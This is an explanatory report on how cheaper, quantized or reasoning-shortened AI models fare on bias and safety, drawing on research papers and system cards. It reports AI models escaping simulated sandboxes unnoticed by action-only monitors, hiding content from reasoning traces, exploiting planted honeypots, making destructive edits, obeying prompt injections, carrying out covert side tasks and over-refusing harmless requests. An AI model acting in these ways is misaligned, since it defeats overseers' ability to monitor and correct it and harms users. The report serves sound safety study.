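A question in the bias benchmark BBQ might be which of two job applicants, one older and one younger, is bad with computers, when the text gives no evidence about either. The right answer to these ambiguous questions is always some version of "unknown".

Rath and Maliakkal asked three models 12,148 such questions, five times each. They counted the questions that never got the stereotyped answer from the original model but got it at least once after quantization.

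| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

Random sampling would have changed a few answers even without quantization, but the small numbers at 8 bits suggest that it accounts for little of the increase at 3 bits. Perplexity was an inconsistent warning sign because it rose by 83% in Phi at 3 bits, which a quality check would catch, but by only 10% in Mistral at 3 bits and 2.8% at 4 bits.

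Rath and Maliakkal argue that a model that can no longer recognize missing information falls back on stereotypes from pretraining. Their averages support only half of this. From 16 bits to 3, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, and stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. By subtraction, answers that named the other person rose from 6.1% to 12.7%, almost exactly as much. The models became readier to name someone without evidence, but the extra answers didn't favour the stereotype. (Individual models may differ. At 3 bits, Mistral chose the stereotype more often than random guessing would.)

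A larger study, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 bias datasets. After correction for running many tests, 11.4% of the average bias scores had changed significantly, and they were as likely to improve as to get worse. Even where the average hadn't changed significantly, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased.

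The 21% comes from open-ended conversations that an automated classifier judged. On some of the datasets, the classifier was right about only 40% to 55% of the bias changes it flagged, so the true figure may be lower. On BBQ, which needs no classifier, 13% to 14% of responses switched.

As with refusals, close decisions changed more often. Responses the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as those it was confident about. Average bias scores changed significantly in about 2% of cases at 8 bits and 9% to 13% at 4 bits. Larger models were not consistently less affected, though the largest had only 14 billion weights.

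The two studies disagree partly because Hua and colleagues didn't test 3-bit models, where Rath and Maliakkal found most of the damage. They also measured answers differently. Rath and Maliakkal had each model write the letter of its answer, while Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answers. Under Hua and colleagues' method, the models gave "unknown" almost no probability on BBQ, so quantization could hardly make them choose it less often.

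### Open-ended answers without a baseline

Ferrara asked quantized versions of Qwen3.6-27B open-ended questions in eight languages, for example whether to enforce a strict schedule at workshops in Lisbon and Havana. An independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers at 5.2 bits per weight, 26.7% at 2.8 bits and 26.6% at 1.1 bits. At every quantization level, the model still refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer on about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions.

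Ferrara didn't run the open-ended test on the full-precision model, so these figures don't show that compression caused the stereotypes. The rate was flat from 5.2 bits down to 1.1, but compression could still have more than doubled it if the original model used stereotypes in 10% of its answers, or barely changed it if the original did so in 24%.

The second explanation is more likely. Going from 5 bits to 1 adds far more rounding error than going from 16 to 5, so if rounding caused the stereotypes, the stereotype rate should have kept climbing. Ferrara also tested five smaller models from other families at 8 bits and 2 bits. The independent judge found stereotypes in 20% to 30% of their answers, with no clear difference between the two widths in any family. Since 8-bit models usually behave much like their originals, the originals probably used stereotypes about as often. But the judge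 scored only 60 answers per build, so it could have missed a moderate increase.

Ferrara's better evidence that compression affects bias comes from CEB, another open-ended benchmark. The same judge found bias in 13.5% of the Qwen model's replies at 5.2 bits and 23.0% at 2.8 bits, with about 960 replies at each level. A second judge also found an increase. This test also lacked a full-precision baseline, and 2.8 bits is lower than the common 4-bit formats, so it doesn't show that an ordinary 4-bit copy is more biased than its original.

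The rate also depends on what counts as a stereotype. A less reliable judge, from the same family as the tested model, found stereotypes in only 4.2% to 7.8% of the answers, while Claude Sonnet 5 found them in about a quarter of the same answers. One Spanish prompt asked for a speech praising the dedication of a team that included colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador. The 1-bit model praised their dedication, creativity and team spirit, and the judges counted this as a stereotype.

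### Changes that averages hide

Average bias can stay flat after compression while bias rises for one group and falls for another. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to stereotypical jobs. In one 3-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, the overall score barely changed, but stereotyped choices rose by about 6 points for sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 points for those with female pronouns.

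The largest changes for particular groups deserve caution. When SparseGPT pruned Llama in the 2:4 pattern, stereotyped choices involving female secretaries fell by 53.1 points, while the overall score fell by 2.2. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 sentences, and the margin of error ran from a 14-point fall to a 78-point fall. Wu and colleagues also selected the largest changes from many jobs and builds, and the most extreme of many noisy estimates usually overstates the real effect.

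The same problem affects the range that Hua and colleagues report, from a 14.1% fall in biased responses about short people to an 18.6% rise for men. Those extremes came from different models, with 14 billion and half a billion weights. Across the quantized versions of the 14-billion-weight model, the changes were a 10.3% fall and a 7% rise. The difference is still large, and an average over all groups would mostly hide it.

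Compression can also reduce one kind of harm while increasing another. According to Ferrara's summary, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping but reduced toxicity. In one example, a Llama model's abusive description of a man scored 0.99 for toxicity. The 3-bit version's description scored 0.34 and contained no swearing, but it still called him incompetent and unintelligent. Zhichao Xu and colleagues likewise warn that a less toxic model can still treat social groups worse, and that compression affects speakers of different dialects unequally.

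### Languages other than English

Most of these studies used only English, and evidence from other languages suggests greater damage. Ferrara cites a 2026 study by Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto that found quantization did the most harm to fairness and safety outside English. Mostly English calibration text could be one reason.

Ferrara's own results vary by language. In the independent judge's ratings, stereotypes became more common in Russian, Japanese and Chinese as the Qwen model lost precision, but not in English or German. In the less reliable judge's ratings, the model answered 48 prompts neutrally every time at 5.2 bits but with a stereotype at least once at 1.1 bits. Of these, ten were in Russian, nine in Chinese, eight in English and two in Spanish.

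These counts can't rank the languages by risk, because the prompts differed in content as well as language. A Russian question about religion and money may be more likely to elicit a stereotype than a Spanish question about a workplace speech. Ferrara has built a fairer test by translating 40 English prompts into the seven other languages. So far he has used it only in a small pilot at the two middle levels of compression. Running it on a full-precision model and an ordinary 4-bit copy would show whether quantization does more harm in some languages than in others.

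## What shorter reasoning does to safety

A reasoning model can use its trace to work out that a request is harmful before it answers, and its overseers can read the trace for signs of misbehaviour. Cutting the trace to save tokens could make both harder. But reasoning can also lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise have refused, so shortening the trace doesn't always make the model less safe.

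### How a trace affects refusal

A chat model without a reasoning trace commits to answering or refusing in its first few words. A reasoning model can first restate the request, recall a rule that covers it, and work out that a request for a short story about a chemist is mostly a request for synthesis instructions.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether this reasoning affects the decision or only follows from one the model has already made. They gave four open models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five replies per trace, and an automated judge scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Suppose a model writes two traces for a prompt, and every reply after one refuses while every reply after the other complies. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across all replies to the prompt but zero within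 each trace. If the traces made no difference, the two standard deviations would be about the same.

Fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined the outcome. However, this model refused so often that its replies varied little even before the trace was fixed.

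Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make models safer. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which more inference computation made models more robust to attack, but *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports the opposite. It measured how strongly Qwen3-14B's activations pointed in the refusal direction as reasoning traces grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. This signal weakened on harmful requests and hardly changed on harmless ones. The paper is about an attack, so it doesn't show that long reasoning weakens refusal in ordinary use.

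It also matters which parts of the trace are removed. *ExpThink* (2026), a method for shortening mathematical reasoning, cut the use of words such as "But", "Wait" and "Hmm" by 78.8% and shortened the average trace from 218 steps to 81. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%, so most of the second thoughts were unnecessary. On a harmful request, though, "wait" may be where the model changes course and refuses. But hesitation can also make a model less safe, as Zhexin Zhang and colleagues found that students trained on R1's wavering traces were easier to attack.

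A model that learns to reason more briefly about mathematics will probably do so on other tasks too. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained to write less in one field wrote less on every kind of task, including work with software tools. A developer could therefore shorten a model's reasoning about harmful requests without including any such requests in the training.

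### Tests on six models

In April 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested this directly. They compared 21 shortened versions with the six models they came from, which had 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Every model always chose its most likely next token, and each version took the same tests as its original. There were four benchmarks, though Zeng and colleagues report AgentHarm results only for Qwen3-8B and its shortened versions:

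- HarmBench has 400 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.
- AgentHarm has 44 harmful tasks in four variants each, which a model carries out in several steps using tools. The score is how much of the harmful work it completes.
- FaithEval asks questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, and counts how often the model recognizes this instead of inventing an answer.
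- MMLU-ProX tests knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages.

Qwen3-8B had the widest range of methods, including L1's reinforcement learning, the "Be concise." instruction, and TokenSkip, which leaves less important tokens out of the trace. The last row is a variant that Zeng and colleagues trained themselves.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Tokens per HarmBench request | Safe replies (HarmBench) | Harmful tasks completed (AgentHarm) | Missing answers recognized (FaithEval) | Accuracy in 29 languages |
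|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 682 | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1, exact length | 553 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| L1, maximum length | 505 | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| "Be concise." | 880 | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 500 | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| Preference-trained | 648 | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

Under exact-length L1, the model gave 40 more unsafe replies out of 400, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. It also completed more of the harmful agent tasks, but that result is less certain because there were only 44 distinct tasks. It improved, however, at recognizing missing answers and at working in other languages. A developer who checked only those two properties would have concluded that L1 made the model more trustworthy.

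The classifier's mistakes probably don't explain the loss. People relabelled 513 of the cases it had judged and agreed with it on 90%, and its errors included both false positives and false negatives.

L1 had much less effect on safety in two smaller models, lowering the share of safe replies by 0.7 to 1.7 points. But those models gave safe replies to fewer than a third of the requests even before shortening, which left little room for a further drop. The smaller one, DeepScaleR-1.5B, also became worse at recognizing missing answers, falling from 51.0% to 34.6% under exact-length L1.

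### Is the length to blame?

Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the losses but didn't test either. Training a model to write less may overwrite part of its safety training, or a shorter trace may leave the model too little room to reconsider a request.

The number of tokens saved is a poor guide to how much safety falls. TokenSkip cut Qwen3-8B's output on HarmBench by 27%, compared with 19% for exact-length L1, but the share of safe replies fell by only 3.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Output on HarmBench got shorter in 16 of the 21 comparisons, and safety fell in 12 of those. Output got longer in the other five, and safety still fell in three of them.

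Neither explanation fits the instruction "Be concise.", which leaves the weights unchanged and made all three models that received it write more on harmful requests, by 29% to 77%. Qwen3-8B still gave 23 more unsafe replies, though some of that increase may be chance. If the length count includes the replies themselves, they could account for part of the extra length, because complying takes more words than refusing. But that can't explain all of it, since the model with the 77% increase gave as many safe replies as before. The instruction shortened the output on the multilingual questions, so someone who tested it only there would have expected it to save tokens everywhere.

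Researchers could use L1 to separate the two explanations, because its exact-length version accepts a target length. They could ask the trained model for traces as long as the original's. If the safe replies returned, the model had been left with too few tokens to reason. If they didn't, the training had probably damaged its tendency to refuse.

### A score that can approve a less safe model

To weigh such losses against the tokens saved, Zeng and colleagues propose an efficiency score:

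E = (s / s₀)² · (L₀ / L)^0.5

Here s₀ and s are a model's benchmark scores before and after shortening, and L₀ and L are its average token counts. A value above 1 counts as a net benefit. The exponents give accuracy more weight than length.

QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, shows what can go wrong. A method called O1-Pruner trained it to reason more briefly (despite the name, it removes no weights). Tokens on HarmBench fell from 1,718 to 847, and safe replies fell from 64.2% to 54.2%:

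E = (54.2 / 64.2)² · (1718 / 847)^0.5 = 0.713 · 1.424 ≈ 1.02

This counts as a slight improvement under the formula, although unsafe replies rose from about 143 in 400 to about 183. Zeng and colleagues write that the method may offer a favourable balance at this size, but note that it is a single case.

The trouble is that saved tokens can pay for lost safety at a fixed rate. Setting E to 1 gives the rate:

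s / s₀ = (L / L₀)^0.25

Halving the output offsets a 16% relative fall in the safety score, and cutting it to a quarter offsets a 29% fall. If QwQ's output had been short enough, it would have offset a drop to 45.4% safe replies.

The conclusion about QwQ also depends on the exponents. Raising the exponent on safety from 2 to 3 lowers E to 0.86, and lowering the exponent on length from 0.5 to 0.3 gives 0.88. Both new exponents are within the range Zeng and colleagues tested in their sensitivity check, but they ran that check only on Qwen3-8B and looked at how the methods ranked.

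Like QwQ, three versions of a Qwen3 model distilled from R1, made by merging the weights of different models, lost safety (7.0 to 9.5 points) while scoring between 1.33 and 1.51. The score can also rank methods in the wrong order. For Qwen3-8B, exact-length L1 scored higher (0.81) than the instruction "Be concise." (0.74), even though the model gave more safe replies with the instruction.

Zeng and colleagues calculate E separately for each benchmark, so L1's 0.81 on HarmBench isn't masked by its 1.39 on multilingual questions. They also recommend publishing the plain changes in score alongside E. A buyer could avoid trading safety for shorter reasoning by setting a minimum safety score and comparing token savings only among the models that reach it.

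### Shorter traces with smaller losses

The preference-trained variant suggests that large losses are avoidable. Zeng and colleagues took pairs of replies that raters had already compared and kept those where the preferred reply was also the shorter one. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. They call the result "alignment-aware", but the training has no separate term for safety, so it protects refusal only as far as raters favored it.

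On two mathematics tests, the Qwen3-8B variant wrote 19.3% fewer tokens and was as accurate as the original, but on two sets of harder contest problems its reasoning traces grew by 4.5% and 6.7%. Its share of safe replies on HarmBench fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10 points for exact-length L1. This smaller loss may partly reflect a smaller reduction in length, since the variant's output on HarmBench was only 5% shorter.

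The same training made two other models safer. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 30.5% safe replies to 34.8%. The newer Qwen3 student of R1 went from 71.5% to 82.2% while writing 73% fewer tokens on HarmBench, which was the largest safety gain in the study and one of the largest cuts in tokens. A model can therefore refuse more while reasoning less. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the choice of pairs or DPO itself caused the improvement.

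A developer who cares mainly about cost has stronger options. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) cut the length of answers by 41.7% to 45.4% on mathematics and by 23.4% to 36.3% on code, with no loss of accuracy. The method finds points where a model keeps reasoning after it has enough to answer, and trains the model to prefer a shorter, verified continuation. This protects correct answers but does nothing specific to preserve refusals.

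### What overseers lose

A trace is also useful to people without access to the model's weights. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that because models reason in human language, overseers can check their traces for an intent to misbehave. They call this opportunity fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives a similar warning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and names commercial pressure as one of the things that could end this opportunity.

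OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a second model, the monitor, could predict what a reasoning model was doing. The 13 tests covered, for example, whether it had cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint. OpenAI plots the results with a measure called G-mean²:

G-mean² = share of real cases flagged · share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

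Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reading the trace worked much better than watching only actions and answers in almost every setting. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length as one thing that could make monitoring harder, because they reward a model for reasoning less. A partial remedy is to ask the model a follow-up question about its behaviour and read the new trace as well, which uses extra tokens only when someone needs it. This helped most when the original reasoning effort was low.

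Short traces may be less trustworthy as well as less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their traces when told to, and got worse the longer they reasoned. If so, a model that reasons briefly would have more control over what a monitor reads.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

The most capable models need less and less written reasoning, even when nobody is trying to shorten it. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. The two publications report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

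凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning traces, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and has no figures for how often it happens in normal use.

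AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to the model's actions, which are all that overseers could check if the reasoning trace disappeared. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of escape attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so these undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

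Cost-cutting doesn't seem to be the main cause of these changes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without writing the reasoning out to better pretraining and to some changes in architecture. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects more evidence for the link with pretraining. It also points to reports that GPT-6 Astra runs its layers in loops, which lets a model do more computation on each token without writing more tokens.

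Price pressure gives developers a reason to welcome models that solve problems without writing out their reasoning, because these models generate fewer tokens. OpenAI found that training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning trace. Distillation trains a model on another model's text, so distilled models could gain this control too.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, name compressed reasoning as one of the things that can separate a trace from what the model actually does. Their remedy is further training that raises the mutual information between trace and output, which measures how much the trace tells a reader about the output:

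I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

H is uncertainty in bits. If a model refuses a request half the time and only refusal matters, H(output) is one bit. Reading the trace removes that whole bit if the trace always shows whether the model will refuse, and none of it if the trace reads the same either way. In three models with degraded traces, this training restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models with intact traces.

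### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A buyer who wants readable reasoning could choose a smaller model and let it write more. In its December 2025 study, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, and ran each at many levels of effort. A smaller model at higher effort could reach about the same capability as a large model at low effort and be easier to monitor. But the smaller model needed more inference compute, and using that compute on the large model would have given slightly more capability. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

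The serving cost depends on how much more the small model has to write. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights answers in 500 tokens. With one user and 16-bit weights, the hardware reads all 140 gigabytes of weights for each token, or 70 terabytes in total. An 8-billion-weight model requires reading only 16 gigabytes per token, so it breaks even at 8.75 times as many tokens. If it needs ten times as many, the total is 80 terabytes, and the user waits at least 14% longer on the same hardware. If it needs only five times as many, its readable reasoning is also cheaper to serve.

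OpenAI's comparison left out waiting time and covered capability only in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI trained each model once, and one of the middle sizes didn't fit the trend. It also trained the models separately at each size, so the results may not carry over to a small model made by distilling or quantizing a large one. A monitor can only report what it reads, so another safeguard has to stop a small model even when it explains clearly how it is going to help with a crime.

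## How the leading developers' cheaper models score on safety

Most of the compressed models that researchers have tested are small and open, but businesses mostly buy from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies sell both large and small models, and with each release they publish a system card describing how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. Comparing large and small models from the same developer is the closest public test of whether cheap commercial models are less safe. In 2026, the cheaper models refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the expensive ones, but they did worse against some attacks and on work that required care.

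### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three versions: Sol (the flagship), Terra (cheaper) and Luna (the cheapest and fastest). OpenAI calls its GPT-6 flagship Astra and uses "Sol" for a cheaper model, so GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol belong to different tiers.

The table shows how often each model behaved acceptably, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
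|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Non-violent crime | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Extremism | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Hate | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Gore | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Sexual content | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Hidden instructions in search results and function calls | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
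| Avoiding destructive edits | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Avoiding destructive edits and completing the task | 44% | 37% | 32% |

The first eight rows cover content that OpenAI's policies prohibit. Luna scored slightly higher than Sol in six of them. The largest gap, on gore, was in Sol's favor but could be due to chance. The scores fit a test of 65 conversations, which would mean that Luna gave only eight more unacceptable replies than Sol. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

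In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will obey them instead of the user. Terra resisted these attacks best and Luna worst, so resistance didn't simply follow price.

Larger models did better at avoiding destructive edits. OpenAI gave each model a task in an environment containing a user's own changes and data, and checked whether the model overwrote them. Luna did so in 27% of cases, compared with 17% for Sol. A model could get a perfect score by editing nothing, so the combined score, which also requires a correct result, is more informative. Sol led on that score too, by 12 points. These failures are unrelated to refusal, but they matter to a company that lets a cheap model edit files unsupervised.

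OpenAI graphs resistance to jailbreak prompts but doesn't list the scores. It comments only on Sol, saying it did about as well as recent models.

### GPT-6

The clearest evidence of a safety gap is in an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna that OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 22. OpenAI had other AI models write prompts that could jailbreak earlier GPT models, then measured how often the new GPT models refused to give unsafe help.

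| Subject of the jailbreak prompts | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe risk | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Luna, the cheapest model, complied with 26.2% of the high-risk biology prompts, almost ten times Astra's rate of 2.7%. The two models' margins of error don't overlap in any of the biology or violence rows, but they do overlap on cybersecurity, where Luna did better than Sol.

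The cheaper GPT-6 models also refused far more of the high-risk biology prompts than the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only 5.8%. The comparison is unfair because the attackers had targeted older models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so exposure to the attacks in training doesn't fully explain the new models' higher refusal rates.

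The gap between the tiers nearly disappears on OpenAI's ordinary refusal tests, so a buyer who checked only those scores would miss most of it. Luna responded safely to 98.5% of the most dangerous biology requests, and Astra and Sol to 99.8%.

OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna refused 4.2% of harmless biology requests, compared with 2.2% for Astra. This makes the result worse for Luna, because a model that refuses more readily should be harder to jailbreak, and Luna was still easier to jailbreak.

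### Claude

Anthropic's smaller models don't consistently score better or worse on safety than its larger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, then its small, fast model, reports that it compared favourably with larger contemporaries on many measures of alignment, meaning roughly whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it could deceive users or take risky actions on its own. But Anthropic didn't fully report the results from scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that Haiku 4.5 often recognized these scenarios as tests, which made the results hard to trust.

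Anthropic found that its mid-tier Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor on most alignment measures but did less well than recent models from the larger Opus and Mythos classes.

Haiku 5.5 followed in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) compares it with larger models on two sets of harmful tasks, one for a coding agent and one for a model controlling a computer. The table shows how many tasks each model refused.

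| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more than Opus 5.5 on both tests, but the differences amount to only about two of the 61 coding requests and three or four of the 112 computer tasks. Opus 5.5 may also just have a different threshold for refusing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it refused malicious requests least often of the models evaluated at the time, but also helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work.

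The gap was larger for prompt injection. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. Haiku was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time. This weakness matters because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends the model for browser use. In another test, fewer than one in 1,000 attempts worked on Haiku 5.5 in coding or computer tasks, but Gray Swan had trained that attacker against earlier Claude models.

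Generations differed much more than tiers did. Haiku 4.5 failed the same benchmark 83.2% of the time. Haiku 5.5 is far more resistant and much cheaper, which counts against the idea that cutting prices must make a developer's models less safe.

*Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests and refused 0.82% of harmless ones, down from 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran this test with nearly the same system prompt as its chat product. Customers who build on the model through Anthropic's API don't get that prompt by default, and without it Haiku 5.5 handled long conversations about weapons worse than its predecessor did. Anthropic advises these customers to add their own safeguards.

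Anthropic's honesty tests also gave mixed results across tiers. Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most of the eight kinds of misleading behaviour tested, such as flattering users or claiming to have finished work it hadn't. But under pressure to say something false, Sonnet 5.5 stuck to what it believed more often than Opus 5.5 did.

### Different safeguards for different tiers

Most of these tests measure the model alone. OpenAI and Anthropic add other safeguards in their products, and these vary by tier.

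OpenAI trained activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These small programs monitor the model's internal activations as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it. Luna doesn't have them. All three models share an older system, in which one classifier detects conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a reasoning model that can block the reply.

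OpenAI doesn't say why it left Luna out, only that it adapted the safeguards "to each model's capability profile". But it rates all three models as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. It has to train a separate set of activation classifiers for each model, so the work involved may be part of the reason.

GPT-6 Sol and Luna have the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models of those names. GPT-6 Luna therefore seems to lack activation classifiers too, even though biology jailbreaks succeeded more often on it than on any other GPT-6 model. Although it is less capable than GPT-6 Sol, it scored above the level that OpenAI uses to indicate High capability on two of four biology tests. On one of these, which tests troubleshooting of virology experiments, it scored 49.1% against a threshold of 31%.

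OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools for outside customers, which the company says takes significant computing power. Astra warrants closer monitoring because it was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

Safety checks raise the cost of running a cheap model by a larger percentage. Suppose a check costs a tenth of a cent per task. If a task costs 9 cents in computing on an expensive model and 0.45 cents on a cheap one, the check adds about 1% to the cost on the expensive model and 22% on the cheap one. Neither company says that this influenced its decisions, but a developer competing on price would have a reason to use fewer checks on its cheapest model.

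Anthropic gives clearer reasons for its choices. Haiku 5.5 has looser cybersecurity safeguards than Anthropic's other recent models, though stricter ones than Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5's safeguards allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's but still block penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Pogorelec reports that, with safeguards off, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the multi-stage hacking challenges in one set, Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%. In biology, Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than either of the cheaper models because Anthropic judges it much more capable of helping to develop new weapons.

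Cheaper models also get fewer tests. OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce prohibited content in real conversations by having it answer past ChatGPT messages, but didn't do this for Terra or Luna. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's knowledge of biological weapons, without the human experts and participants it uses for its most advanced models. Testing cheaper models less makes sense if the main worry is a catastrophe that only a very capable model could cause, but it makes less sense for everyday harms, since people use cheap models for much of their routine work.

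### When a weak model looks safe

A model causes harm only if it tries to do something harmful and succeeds:

P(harm) = P(tries) · P(succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose a large model attempts 10% of harmful tasks and completes 80% of those, while a small one attempts 30% and completes 20% of those. The large model completes 8% of all the harmful tasks and the small one 6%, so the small model looks safer even though it attempts three times as many.

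One of OpenAI's tests separates how often a model tries to misbehave from how often its attempts succeed. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises containing a honeypot, a planted weakness that they were supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, while GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%. Sol's attempts therefore worked 89% of the time and Luna's 50%. If Luna's attempts had worked as often as Sol's, it would have succeeded in about 17.5% of cases. Most of the gap therefore comes from Luna trying less often, which may be partly because it didn't find the weakness.

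The GPT-6 models made no attempt on the honeypot, so a model's safety score can also improve without the model becoming less capable. In another test, OpenAI placed a message board where a model might find it, with messages urging the model to take unauthorized actions. GPT-6 Luna took none, but it found the board in only 76% of runs, while the other models found it in at least 96%. OpenAI counted only the runs in which a model found the board, so Luna's perfect score doesn't come from failing to find it.

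Anthropic tested whether its models could secretly carry out a harmful side task while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic, Haiku's rate was lower partly because it often declined to try and partly because the monitor caught most of its attempts. Only the refusals are evidence of better intentions, and Anthropic doesn't say in its summary how much of the gap they explain.

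A less capable model puts people at less risk, because a criminal gains little if it agrees to help and then fails. A rough measure of the danger would combine how easily someone can jailbreak a model with how much the model can then do. The table shows the share of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks that worked on each GPT-6 model, multiplied by the model's score on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws in large programs.

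| Model | Jailbreaks that worked | Score at finding flaws | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8.5% | 85.4% | 7.3% |
| Sol | 20.2% | 66.3% | 13.4% |
| Luna | 12.5% | 34.2% | 4.3% |

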